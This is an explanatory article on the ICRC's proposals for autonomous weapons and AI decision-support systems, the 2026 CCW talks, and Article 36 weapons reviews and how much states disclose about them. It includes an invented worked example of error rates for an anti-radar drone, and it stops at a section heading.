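# The ICRC and legal scholars on weapons reviews and the transparency of military AI

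## What the ICRC asks of states on autonomous weapons and AI decision support

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva. Through the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and other treaties, states have given it a mandate to protect and assist people affected by armed conflict. It also promotes and helps to develop international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how armies may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. When a new weapon appears, the ICRC looks at its actual or foreseeable effects on civilians and combatants and raises its concerns with governments. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated April 2025, calls this approach "effects-based". The ICRC's legal views are influential because military lawyers and diplomats cite its commentaries and it helped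 develop many of the existing rules on weapons. Its views are not binding, because states make the law by treaty and by practice, and a government that reads a rule differently can act on its own reading.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to check whether the use of a new weapon would break international law, a process known as a weapons review. The article does not oblige a state to show anyone the result, but a state that wants to be open can disclose that it reviews weapons, how it reviews them, or what it concluded about a particular weapon. The ICRC's proposals on military AI deal mostly with what weapons may do and what the people who use them need to know, rather than with reviews or their disclosure. The proposals start from three rules of IHL.

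Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Fighters who are *hors de combat* (wounded, sick or surrendering) have their own protection. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do whatever is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

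### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In its position and background paper of 12 May 2021, the ICRC (2021) defines an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person launches the weapon or switches it on, its sensors register things like heat, shape, movement, weight or radar signals, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised pattern such as the radar signature of a type of warship. As a rule of thumb, the ICRC asks whether a person chose the specific target.

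A weapon can meet the definition without using AI. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon because the pressure of a foot or a wheel sets it off, and the soldier who laid it does not choose which person or vehicle that will be. The definition also covers the guns that warships use against incoming missiles, the active protection systems on some tanks, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. It does not cover a drone that steers itself towards a target picked by its operator, because only the navigation is autonomous.

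The operator of a loitering munition sent against enemy radars knows the signature it looks for, the area it will patrol and roughly how long it can stay up. Which radar will trigger it, when, and who will be nearby depend on events after the launch. This creates a legal difficulty, because distinction, proportionality and precautions all require a human judgement about a particular attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a legal paper first published in October 2025, concludes that the user must assess, at the moment of activation, every strike the weapon could make across the whole area and period of its operation, allowing for foreseeable changes during that time. The ICRC therefore treats the attack as beginning at activation, though it concedes that opinions differ on this. Such an assessment is manageable only if there are few possible outcomes,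 and most of the limits the ICRC proposes are ways of reducing their number.

### The position of May 2021

From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree on limits, but it left open whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. In 2021 it backed new, legally binding rules. Peter Maurer, then its president, hoped they would "collectively draw a line that is in the interest of people", as Human Rights Watch reported in *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021). The ICRC's position is to ban two categories of autonomous weapon and restrict the others, which is narrower than that headline suggests.

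The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. IHL already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and a user who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot direct the weapon at a military objective. Machine learning makes the problem worse because even a weapon's makers may not understand how it works, and some systems could keep changing their targeting parameters after launch. For this category, the ICRC is largely asking states to write down a prohibition that it thinks follows from existing law, so that everybody knows which weapons it covers.

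The proposed ban on weapons that target people goes further. The ethical argument for it is that a person deciding whether to kill can deliberate, bear responsibility and hold back even where the law would permit the shot, while a sensor that matches people to a profile cannot. The legal argument is that a person's status can change quickly and subtly. In the 2025 paper's example, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one may look much the same to a sensor. Even the white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France read it as surrender while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations, but it does not say that every use would be illegal. A treaty ban would therefore add to the law, as the ban on anti-personnel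 landmines did in 1997.

All other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within four kinds of limit:

- **Targets.** The weapon should strike only military objectives by nature, which are military in themselves, such as tanks, warships and radars. A truck that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they are using it, and its shape is the same as that of a truck full of fleeing civilians.
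- **Duration, area and scale.** The longer a weapon operates, the wider it roams and the more strikes it can make, the likelier it is that the facts will have moved on from what its user assessed.
- **Situations.** Use should be confined to places without civilians or civilian objects, such as the high seas away from shipping lanes or a fenced compound. This reduces both mistaken strikes and incidental harm.
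- **Human supervision.** The law requires attackers to cancel an attack that proves unlawful, and they can do so only if they are watching and have time to switch the weapon off. Where supervision is not feasible, the ICRC's later texts ask for a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon.

The ICRC says it took these limits from existing practice. In 2021, most armed forces used autonomous weapons against objects, for short periods, away from civilians and supervised by an operator. This makes the proposals look modest, but an army that follows such limits by choice may still object to a treaty that would require it to follow them in a future war.

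Proponents of autonomy reply, according to the background paper, that autonomous weapons react faster than people, can close off an area without soldiers to guard it, and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and that one operator can field many of them. Some proponents also expect them to be more precise and to comply better with IHL than human soldiers do. The ICRC answers that this is the wrong comparison. In its view, the choice is between people who pick the targets of their weapons and people who do not, and the second group always knows less about what it will hit. This is a good point about what users know, but it does not settle how often each kind of weapon hits the wrong thing, and the background paper gives no error rates for either.

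### From the 2021 position to the CCW decision of November 2026

The main forum for the subject is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2016 and works by consensus, so a single state can block agreement. Under its United Nations (2025) mandate, the group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument.

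Outside the group, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly asked states in October 2023 to conclude negotiations on a binding instrument by 2026, as UN News reported in *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The legal paper of October 2025 kept the 2021 recommendations and tied each more closely to particular rules of IHL. It also added that, as a precaution, the law may require a commander to use a different weapon instead of an autonomous one, if that is feasible and the other weapon allows a human to intervene or to warn civilians.

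The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), dated August, calls the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but identifies two serious gaps. To fill the first, it proposes a paragraph prohibiting the development and use of systems that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the law on anti-personnel mines. The second proposal would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, a restriction the group had removed from earlier drafts. The ICRC also cites risks beyond the battlefield: police forces might adopt anti-personnel systems, and armed groups or criminals might obtain them.

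On 25 August Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal, warning in the text the ICRC published that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by allowing machines to target people autonomously. The Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported that the appeal did not call for a blanket ban and that the two organisations had not confirmed any battlefield use. According to the United Nations' summary, *UN Geneva press briefing chaired by Alessandra Vellucci, Director, UN Information Service* (2026), the ICRC's Laurent Gisel made a narrower statement to reporters that day. He said there was no confirmed evidence of fully autonomous weapons targeting human beings, but that autonomous defences on ships had long been in service and had caused casualties among combatants. He declined to comment on a reported case in Ukraine in which an AI-guided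 weapon had allegedly killed three civilians.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), 76 states then supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The decision on whether to negotiate fell to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots reported a higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although supporting an instrument may not be quite the same as supporting immediate talks. The ICRC again urged states to act in *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

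States did not agree to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened in closed-door talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November. Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the last night it had become a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. The final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold sympathises with the treaty's supporters and relies partly on corridor remarks by delegates, but other accounts agree on the result. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 states parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The expert group will continue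 drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the rules should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞. The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, which covered the elements of an instrument rather than the instrument itself.

The states that resist new binding rules have reasonable arguments. All CCW parties accept that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and some think national measures are enough to enforce it. The ICRC grants that IHL imposes strict constraints on these weapons, and that a rigorous weapons review should already lead a state to adopt many of the limits the ICRC proposes. Reciprocity is also a concern. According to the ICRC's own legal paper, military powers are reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without the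 major powers would face the same difficulty.

The ICRC replies that states disagree about what the existing rules require, so each would be enforcing its own version, and that reviews cannot replace commonly agreed limits. It also points to timing, since states banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war, whereas the restrictions on landmines came late and took two decades to become a ban. The reply is strongest for unpredictable weapons, where a treaty would mostly clarify a prohibition that the ICRC already finds in the law. During the November talks, negotiators considered wording under which the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. A ban on unpredictable systems might well fit that wording, but a ban on targeting people would be much harder to fit, because states would be giving up something that the law does not clearly forbid today.

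### AI decision support

Most military AI is used for tasks other than firing weapons. An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) draws on satellite images, sensor data, social media or phone signals to give people analyses, recommendations or predictions, for instance about whom or what to attack or whom to detain. These systems fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a human still makes the decision. The ICRC discussed them at length in its April 2025 submission but did not ask for a general ban on them.

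The ICRC sees benefits for civilians in AI decision support. A commander who has more complete information sooner can choose a weapon or an angle of attack that does less damage. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack would harm, as one input to the proportionality assessment. AI could also gather open-source information about who is living in a city under attack, track the movements of civilians, or recognise the emblems that mark a hospital. The ICRC would like armed forces to build tools specifically for these purposes, rather than rely on better targeting to reduce civilian harm as a by-product.

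The ICRC's first concern is that AI works best with clear goals and representative data, which are both scarce in war. Conditions change quickly, the enemy tries to deceive, and good data from one conflict may not apply to the next. Training data can also become outdated almost as soon as the fighting starts, because each side adapts its behaviour to surprise the other. If several systems feed into one planning process, an error in one can spread through the rest.

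Users of decision-support systems can fall into automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information casts doubt on it. The ICRC, citing an expert consultation, says that this bias is especially pronounced under stress. Speed is one of the main reasons armed forces buy these systems, and it adds to the pressure on users. The ICRC fears that a commander may become a "human rubber stamp" who launches an attack solely because the system recommended it. The law would still treat the commander as the one who decided, but in practice nobody would have assessed whether the attack was lawful, and the system would differ little from an autonomous weapon.

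An annex to the submission sets out 16 recommendations, which the ICRC calls preliminary. The guiding one is that AI must support, not displace, human judgement in decisions that put life, liberty or dignity at risk. The ICRC also recommends that datasets represent the place where the system will operate, including its civilians. Developers should test systems against realistic civilian behaviour and enemy deception, examine both whether the outputs are correct and how users respond to them, and test again whenever the system or its intended use changes. The ICRC also wants states to include these tools in weapons reviews when they are part of a weapon or of how forces use one.

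The ICRC asks armed forces in the field to consider first whether to use an AI decision support system (AI-DSS) at all. It would keep these systems out of nuclear command and control, and would forbid their use to generate target profiles for weapons that attack people autonomously. Users should have training in the system's weaknesses and in their own tendency to over-trust it. They must check its outputs against all other information reasonably available, and must never base a legal assessment on an output alone. The ICRC also suggests "tactical patience", which means slowing down on purpose at certain points to leave time for deliberation, although many forces want the technology because it is fast. After an operation, users should review the system's performance and its effects on civilians, and suspend its use if they find a problem.

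### Who receives the information

The transparency that the ICRC recommends in the annex is nearly always for the user. It says developers should "maximize transparency and explainability" in how a system functions so that the person operating it can follow the link from input to output and challenge the result. Developers should also record the limits of their testing, including whether a system has only run in simulation, and make that record available to users. The ICRC sets out what users should examine in reviews after an operation but does not say who else should read the findings. It does not ask states to publish anything in any of the 16 recommendations.

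The ICRC's 2021 background paper considers a somewhat wider group of people who need to understand a weapon. The ICRC argues that opacity prevents the lawyer who has to review a weapon, as well as the soldier who uses it, from understanding it well enough. It adds that someone must be able to explain afterwards why a particular person or object was struck, so that those who break the law can be held to account. That explanation could go to someone outside the armed forces, such as a civilian court, but the paper does not say that it should. Giving it to a military investigator working in secret would meet the requirement equally well.

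The working paper of August 2026 supports a draft clause that would require the operation of autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable, again without specifying for whom. In their joint appeal of the same month, Guterres and Spoljaric warned of a world in which accountability is "increasingly elusive" because responsibility for errors and breaches is harder to establish. As a remedy, they asked for a treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions, but they did not ask states to disclose whether they review their weapons, how, or what they find.

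## How a weapons review works and what AI changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is one sentence long. When a state that has joined the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether using the weapon would, "in some or all circumstances", break the protocol or "any other rule of international law" that binds the state. The drafters did not define these terms or set a procedure, so states and scholars have had to work out both.

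Lawand (2006) wrote the standard guidance, *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, for the ICRC, and government experts from ten countries commented on drafts. The guide does not discuss AI, and it relies heavily on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol. The ICRC has announced an update to the guide, but no new edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. The ICRC has also finished updating its commentaries on the four Geneva Conventions and is turning to the protocols next. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, re-examines the article with AI in mind and still uses the 2006 guide throughout.

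### What the words require

Because Article 36 covers the "study" of a weapon, the duty to review it begins in the research phase. Lawand says a state that makes its own weapons should review them as concepts, again as prototypes, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys weapons should finish its review before it signs the purchase agreement, and cannot rely on a legal opinion from the seller or another government. One reason to start early is to avoid wasting money, since procurement can take years and the weapon may turn out to be unusable. Buchan also favours starting early, but thinks an early review can be light. He reads "study" broadly. In his view, a government is already studying a private company's weapon when it examines it for a legally required export licence, and police surveillance software comes under Article 36 once officials see a military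 use for it.

"New" means new to the state, so a second-hand missile counts. Lawand includes existing weapons if the state modifies them in a way that alters their function, or if it joins a treaty that may affect their legality. Buchan says a modified weapon needs a new review only if the change is material. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require one, but adapting software that defends the state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into theirs would. He rejects the view that reviews of autonomous weapons should continue throughout their service life, a position he finds in Australian policy and in the work of Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders.

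The phrase "weapon, means or method" covers more than weapons. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks. A means of warfare can also be equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the general way forces use either, such as high-altitude bombing or sending drones in swarms, rather than a particular unit's tactics. States disagree about whether software that only deletes data or disables a network is a weapon.

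It is also hard to say where a weapon system ends. The Netherlands and Switzerland include a targeting sensor if it is a critical component of a missile system. Buchan treats the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, as one weapon because an unbroken chain runs from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. The boundary matters little for most states, because whatever falls outside the weapon is probably a means of warfare and needs a review anyway. But it does matter in the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

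"In some or all circumstances" refers to the normal or expected use of the weapon. Soldiers can misuse almost anything, and reviewers do not have to foresee every misuse, but they must separate lawful uses from unlawful ones. For example, Buchan says a reviewer should approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for use against structures or vehicles with no people present.

The last phrase, "any other rule of international law", extends the review beyond IHL to human rights and environmental law. For an AI system that watches a whole city, for instance, reviewers may have to ask whether the right to privacy applies abroad and whether combatants have it too. Opinions differ on how reviewers should use the Martens clause, a provision from 1899 that protects people through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. Lawand would have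 reviewers test a weapon directly against these principles if no other rule applies. Buchan finds no support for this in state practice and sees the clause only as an aid to interpreting other rules. The answer could decide whether an autonomous weapon that targets people passes review, because such a weapon might violate public conscience even if no specific rule forbids it.

### From trigger to verdict

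A review starts when somebody refers a weapon to the reviewers. Lawand recommends that states require every office that develops, buys or modifies weapons to refer them for review, and that states also let reviewers open cases themselves, as in Norway and Sweden. Six states had made their procedures available to the ICRC by 2006. Four of them used a committee, while Australia and the United States gave the job to a senior military lawyer who consulted specialists. Buchan points out that the law even allows a battlefield commander to conduct a review with a legal adviser, though he doubts that they could properly review a complex AI system.

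The reviewers then need evidence. Lawand lists the weapon's technical description and intended targets, the accuracy and reliability of its targeting mechanism (including failure rates), the area it affects, the wounds and deaths it is likely to cause, and any damage to the environment. Reviewers should be able to demand more information and order tests. She therefore wants doctors, engineers and environmental experts involved as well as lawyers.

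The legal analysis begins with bans and restrictions on specific weapons, such as poison, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. If none applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules, which forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, strike indiscriminately or do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions are harder to apply in a review because they depend on the facts of each attack, but the reviewer can still judge whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully in foreseeable situations. For example, a bomb with a very wide blast may be lawful against an isolated depot but very hard to use lawfully in a town.

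The reviewer can approve the weapon, approve it with conditions, ask for design changes, or reject it. The armed forces should write any conditions into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. Lawand argues that if the reviewer finds that the law prohibits the weapon, the state must stop developing or buying it. She also recommends keeping an archive of decisions. The findings can stay secret, but she reads Article 84 of the protocol as requiring the state to share its review procedure with the other parties.

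Buchan thinks a review can do the most good by setting conditions on a weapon's use. He imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer cannot know where a commander will send it, but can supply a checklist of the conditions in which it works. Buchan applies the same idea to Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks suspected fighters to their homes. He says the reviewer should warn commanders that strikes on homes risk excessive civilian harm, require them to estimate that harm carefully before each attack, and tell them to consider waiting or using a smaller munition.

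He calls this a "dyadic" process, involving both the reviewer and the commander. In his article, though, nearly all the information passes from the reviewer to the commander. Information from the commander matters as much, because troops in the field are often the first to see a weapon go wrong. Lawand provides for this by calling for a new review when evidence emerges about a weapon's performance. The process also carries the danger that a reviewer with doubts about a system will approve it with a long list of warnings and leave a commander under fire to work through them. Buchan accepts that some systems will have to fail review because no workable condition makes them safe enough.

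### States outside the protocol

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel and Turkey have not. Article 36 does not bind them as a treaty rule, so any duty to review weapons would have to come from another treaty or from customary law, the practices states follow because they believe the law requires them.

According to the 2006 guide, states must not use illegal weapons, so a responsible state has to find out whether its new weapons are legal. Lawand says only that this duty "arguably" binds all states. By 2019 the ICRC was also relying on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. Buchan accepts that Common Article 1 requires some form of review, but a narrower one that would cover only IHL and would have to take place before a weapon enters service, rather than from the first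 study. He cites Natalia Jevglevskaja, who in 2018 called it "fallacious" to derive a duty identical to the one in Article 36 from Common Article 1.

Jevglevskaja also found too little state practice to establish a customary rule. Custom is generally hard to prove when nearly every state has joined a treaty, because the parties may simply be obeying the treaty and few states remain whose conduct could show that a separate custom exists. This problem is known as the Baxter paradox. International courts sometimes treat very wide membership as evidence of custom, especially if successive treaties contain the same rule. Buchan mentions the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as an earlier example of a review obligation. This is a generous reading, because the declaration only committed its parties to reach an understanding about future weapons when somebody made a precise proposal.

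State practice weakens the case that customary law requires weapons reviews. Many parties to the protocol are not known to conduct them, and Israel and the United States are the only non-parties known to do so. The United States set up a formal procedure in 1974, three years before the protocol, but it treats reviews as policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel praises reviews but does not call them a duty under customary law.

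A delegation, apparently Turkey's, took a similar position on the CCW expert group's 2026 report. According to a United Nations transcript, it said the report's paragraph on legal reviews applied to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. The evidence makes it hard to argue that a customary rule as broad as Article 36 exists. The United States can therefore narrow its reviews, or even stop them, without breaching any duty it recognises under Article 36.

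### What AI changes

A reviewer has to be able to predict what a weapon will do. The ICRC's legal paper on autonomous weapons concludes that they must be understandable, predictable and explainable enough for the reviewer to anticipate how they will operate. Machine-learning systems often fall short of this, and Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a good record in tests may be "more luck than judgement".

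Tests are also less informative if the battlefield differs from the test range, whether because the training data was poor or the enemy has adapted. An enemy can also attack the software through weaknesses that an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal. Hackers might reprogram a system to strike civilians, or someone might alter the appearance of a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military transport.

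Buchan puts the burden on the technical experts, who must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may limit it to defensive use or to stable environments, or require direct human control at all times. If those measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon. Giving the experts this burden seems sensible, but it depends on reviewers who know enough to recognize a weak answer and developers who are willing to share the details.

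A weapon whose software keeps learning may change after a reviewer has approved it. The ICRC says a state must conduct a new review if machine learning changes how an autonomous weapon selects or attacks targets. Buchan rejects continuous review, but a new review would probably be required under his material-change test too. In practice, he and the advocates of lifelong review may differ little, because a state would have to monitor a learning system continuously to know whether it had changed materially, even if the law required a new legal opinion only occasionally.

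### An invented example: the anti-radar drone

Suppose a state is reviewing a loitering drone that dives on enemy radars, and the drone wrongly strikes 2 in every 1,000 civilian emitters it meets, such as the navigation radars on fishing boats. The navy wants to use it along a coast with 50 civilian emitters. If the drone meets all 50 and its errors are independent, the chance that it strikes none of them is 0.998^50, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 9.5%.

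IHL sets no numerical threshold for such a risk. Lawand includes failure rates in the evidence but gives no figure at which a weapon fails review, so the reviewer has to decide what to do about the 9.5%. The reviewer could approve the drone for the open sea but forbid its use near harbours, cap the number of civilian emitters in the patrol area, or require an operator who can call off a dive. The commander would still have to find out how many boats were there that day and judge whether the expected harm was excessive. The ICRC's proposed limits would keep the drone away from civilian objects altogether.

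Suppose that a software update, intended to catch radars that switch on only briefly, raises the error rate to 1 in 100. Over the same coast, the chance of at least one wrongful strike rises to about 39.5%. To bring that chance back to roughly its old level, the navy would have to use the drone in an area with only about 10 civilian emitters. If the original approval allowed up to 50, that limit no longer gives the protection the reviewer intended. Because the update has changed how the drone selects targets, there is a strong case for a new review under both the ICRC's test and Buchan's.

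However, the state may not notice the change. If engineers tested the updated drone against 100 civilian emitters, they would see no errors about 37% of the time and might conclude that nothing was wrong. It would be safer for the reviewers to check every update to the targeting software, without waiting for evidence of harm. The calculation also assumes that the emitters in the tests resemble those on the coast. If every boat in the harbour carries the same model of radar, and the software confuses that model with a military one, an average from the test range will be badly misleading.

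### When decision-support systems need a review

Article 36 less obviously covers AI decision-support systems, because they do not fire anything. In the seventh recommendation of its April 2025 submission, the ICRC says states "must" review these systems if they are part of a weapon system or part of the process by which forces are expected to use a weapon system. The review has to consider automation bias as well as the software's technical features. The state must update it whenever forces use the system in a new way or modify it in a way that changes its function or effects. For all other AI systems involved in decisions to use force or detain people, the ICRC asks states to consider a review at least as a matter of policy or good practice.

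Buchan counts software as a means of warfare only if it is used for targeting, which excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship to navigate. He includes Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy?, which Israel used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as targets. All three systems help the army to find what it attacks, and he thinks they need a review even though humans make the final decision. Klaudia Klonowska, whom he cites, reaches a similar result by treating such systems as at least methods of warfare.

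US practice is narrower. A US Army regulation of 1979 limits a "weapons system" to the weapon and those necessary components that directly injure people or damage property. Software that recommends targets does neither, so it would probably not be reviewed under that definition. The broader reading fits the purpose of Article 36 better, because a review of the bomb alone would miss a software fault that could send the bomb to the wrong house.

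The CCW expert group may have widened the scope of weapons reviews in September 2026. Its report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", where earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. The group's chair said the meaning was essentially the same. Aurel Sari disagrees in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. He argues that the new wording, read literally, could cover any sensor or analytical tool capable of contributing to an autonomous strike, and might make it subject to review under Article 36. He is not sure that states intended this. In a network of such components, the sensor that finds a target and the software that confirms it can change from one strike to the next, so a reviewer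 may not know in advance which combinations to examine.

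## Which states review weapons and what they make public

Article 36 does not mention disclosure, so any duty to disclose has to come from elsewhere in Additional Protocol I. In its 1987 commentary, the ICRC reads Article 36 as implying that each party must set up an internal review procedure, and adds that other parties "can ask to be informed" about it. Lawand supports this by citing Article 84, which requires parties to send one another, as soon as possible, the laws and regulations they adopt to ensure the protocol is applied. If a review procedure counts as one of those regulations, a state should circulate it without being asked.

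Lawand's reading of Article 84 is plausible, but a government could say that an instruction to its own staff is neither a law nor a regulation. Of the six states whose procedures Lawand had, only Sweden had created its procedure by government ordinance. The other five relied on instructions, directives or orders from their defence ministries. France and the United Kingdom told the ICRC that they reviewed weapons under such instructions, but did not supply the texts. This did not breach Article 84, because the ICRC is not a party to the protocol, but it suggests that neither government thought of its instructions as something to circulate. Even on Lawand's reading, Article 84 gives a right to see the procedures only to the other parties, not to journalists, members of parliament or the general public.

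J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, the head of international law at the Dutch defence ministry, agrees with Lawand that international law does not oblige states to publish a review's conclusions, but he notes in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) that a state's own law may require it. States came closest to endorsing publication in 1999, at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together all parties to the Geneva Conventions. The conference encouraged transparency about review "mechanisms, procedures and evaluations". The next conference, in 2003, invited states to exchange experience on procedures only. At a round table in Sanremo in 2016, the ICRC likewise wanted states to share their processes, "not necessarily the outcomes".

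### Counting the states that review weapons

Published counts of the states that review weapons use different criteria. In the mid-2000s, 166 states had joined the protocol, and observers had identified formal, full-time review programmes in nine of them. That figure left out the United States, which is not a party, and any state whose lawyers examined weapons only as the need arose. In Sanremo, ICRC legal adviser Gilles Giacca said that between 15 and 20 of the 174 parties were known to conduct their own reviews. His examples included the United States, so the figure is not strictly a share of the parties. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) put the worldwide number at fewer than 20, with only Australia and New Zealand on record in the Asia-Pacific region. The later counts use a looser test, so they do not show that the number of reviewing states doubled.

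The most detailed source is the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a set of national entries that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) based on a questionnaire to governments. It covers New Zealand, the United States and seven European countries: Sweden, Norway, the United Kingdom, Germany, Switzerland, Belgium and the Netherlands. These are not the same nine states as in the earlier count, which could not have included the United States. The compendium leaves out at least one state with a review procedure, Australia, which had given its procedure to the ICRC by 2006.

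In March 2024, Rain Liivoja, a law professor who has taken part in the CCW expert group, reported in the Lieber Institute's series that Estonia and Finland had formalised their review procedures and that France had issued instructions to guide its reviews. Counting Israel, the sources cited so far name 14 reviewing states: Australia, Belgium, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Liivoja's estimate that "a handful" of states appear to carry out reviews therefore looks a little low.

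All these figures depend on governments disclosing their practices. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, wrote that the "vast majority" of states had no review procedure, but the evidence shows only that most states have not disclosed one. Germany reviewed weapons in a different format before it set up its present steering group in 2015, and a survey that looked only for permanent bodies might have missed those earlier reviews. A small army that buys a few simple weapons may ask a legal adviser at the time of purchase and never write down a procedure. Liivoja thinks such rudimentary advice might be enough to identify a banned landmine, though not to assess an autonomous weapon.

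Still, the silence of some 150 governments is probably some evidence that they do not review weapons, since a state can say that it conducts reviews without revealing anything about its weapons. Giacca said that many states rely on information from manufacturers and on reviews by others, which Lawand does not accept as a substitute for a state's own review. Even some states that now support reviews were slow to start them. Switzerland, for example, did not conduct them systematically until 2007.

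### What five states disclose

Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States acknowledge that they review weapons. They differ in how much they disclose about their procedures and, to a greater extent, about their conclusions. The table draws on accounts by Lawand, Boulanin and Verbruggen, and Boddens Hosang, so some of its entries date from 2006 or 2017.

| State | Procedure | Access to conclusions |
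|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Ministerial decision of 2014; the review commission dates from 1978 | On a government website in Dutch, with some redactions |
| Sweden | Ordinance in the national code of statutes | On request, unless classified |
| Australia | Defence instruction of 2005, supplied to the ICRC | Under the Freedom of Information Act, with exemptions |
| United States | Published Defense Department, Army, Navy and Air Force rules | Accounts conflict |
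| United Kingdom | Instructions not supplied to the ICRC by 2006; process described to SIPRI in 2017 | No access rule in its SIPRI entry |

Sweden gives its reviewers the most independence. The government appoints the members of the review delegation, but the delegation is not part of the government. It examines two or three weapons a year, including police and coast guard weapons, and reports to the government annually. Anyone can request its decisions under Sweden's principle of public access to official documents.

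Accounts differ on whether the public can see US weapons reviews. Lawand, citing a 2001 presentation by W. Hays Parks of the US Army's legal office, states that most review reports are unclassified and available to the public under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the 2017 compendium, the records are classified because they contain proprietary data and classified information, and generally only the office that produced a record may consult it. The US may have restricted access between 2001 and 2017, or Parks may have been referring to the legal opinions and the compendium to complete files with the technical evidence attached.

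The United States is far more open about procedure. Readers can look up how each military service defines a weapon and which official must arrange the review. As of 2017, a published directive required three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they entered service. This policy check was separate from the legal review.

British military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre write the legal advice on each weapon, and a colleague there peer-reviews it. Officials have described this process to SIPRI, and a British colonel discussed it in Sanremo. Article 36, a campaign group named after the provision, called for more transparency in UK reviews in February 2012, according to *Weapons reviews*, its own publications list. In 2015 it published a post on reviews worldwide with "virtually no public scrutiny" in the title.

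People may see few weapons reviews even where they have a legal right to request documents. Lawand lists Belgium among the states whose review decisions fall under a public-access law. According to the compendium, Belgium's reviews are unclassified, but officials can consult them only on a need-to-know basis. Germany decides on access case by case, and New Zealand says its official information law may allow public access.

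### The Dutch record

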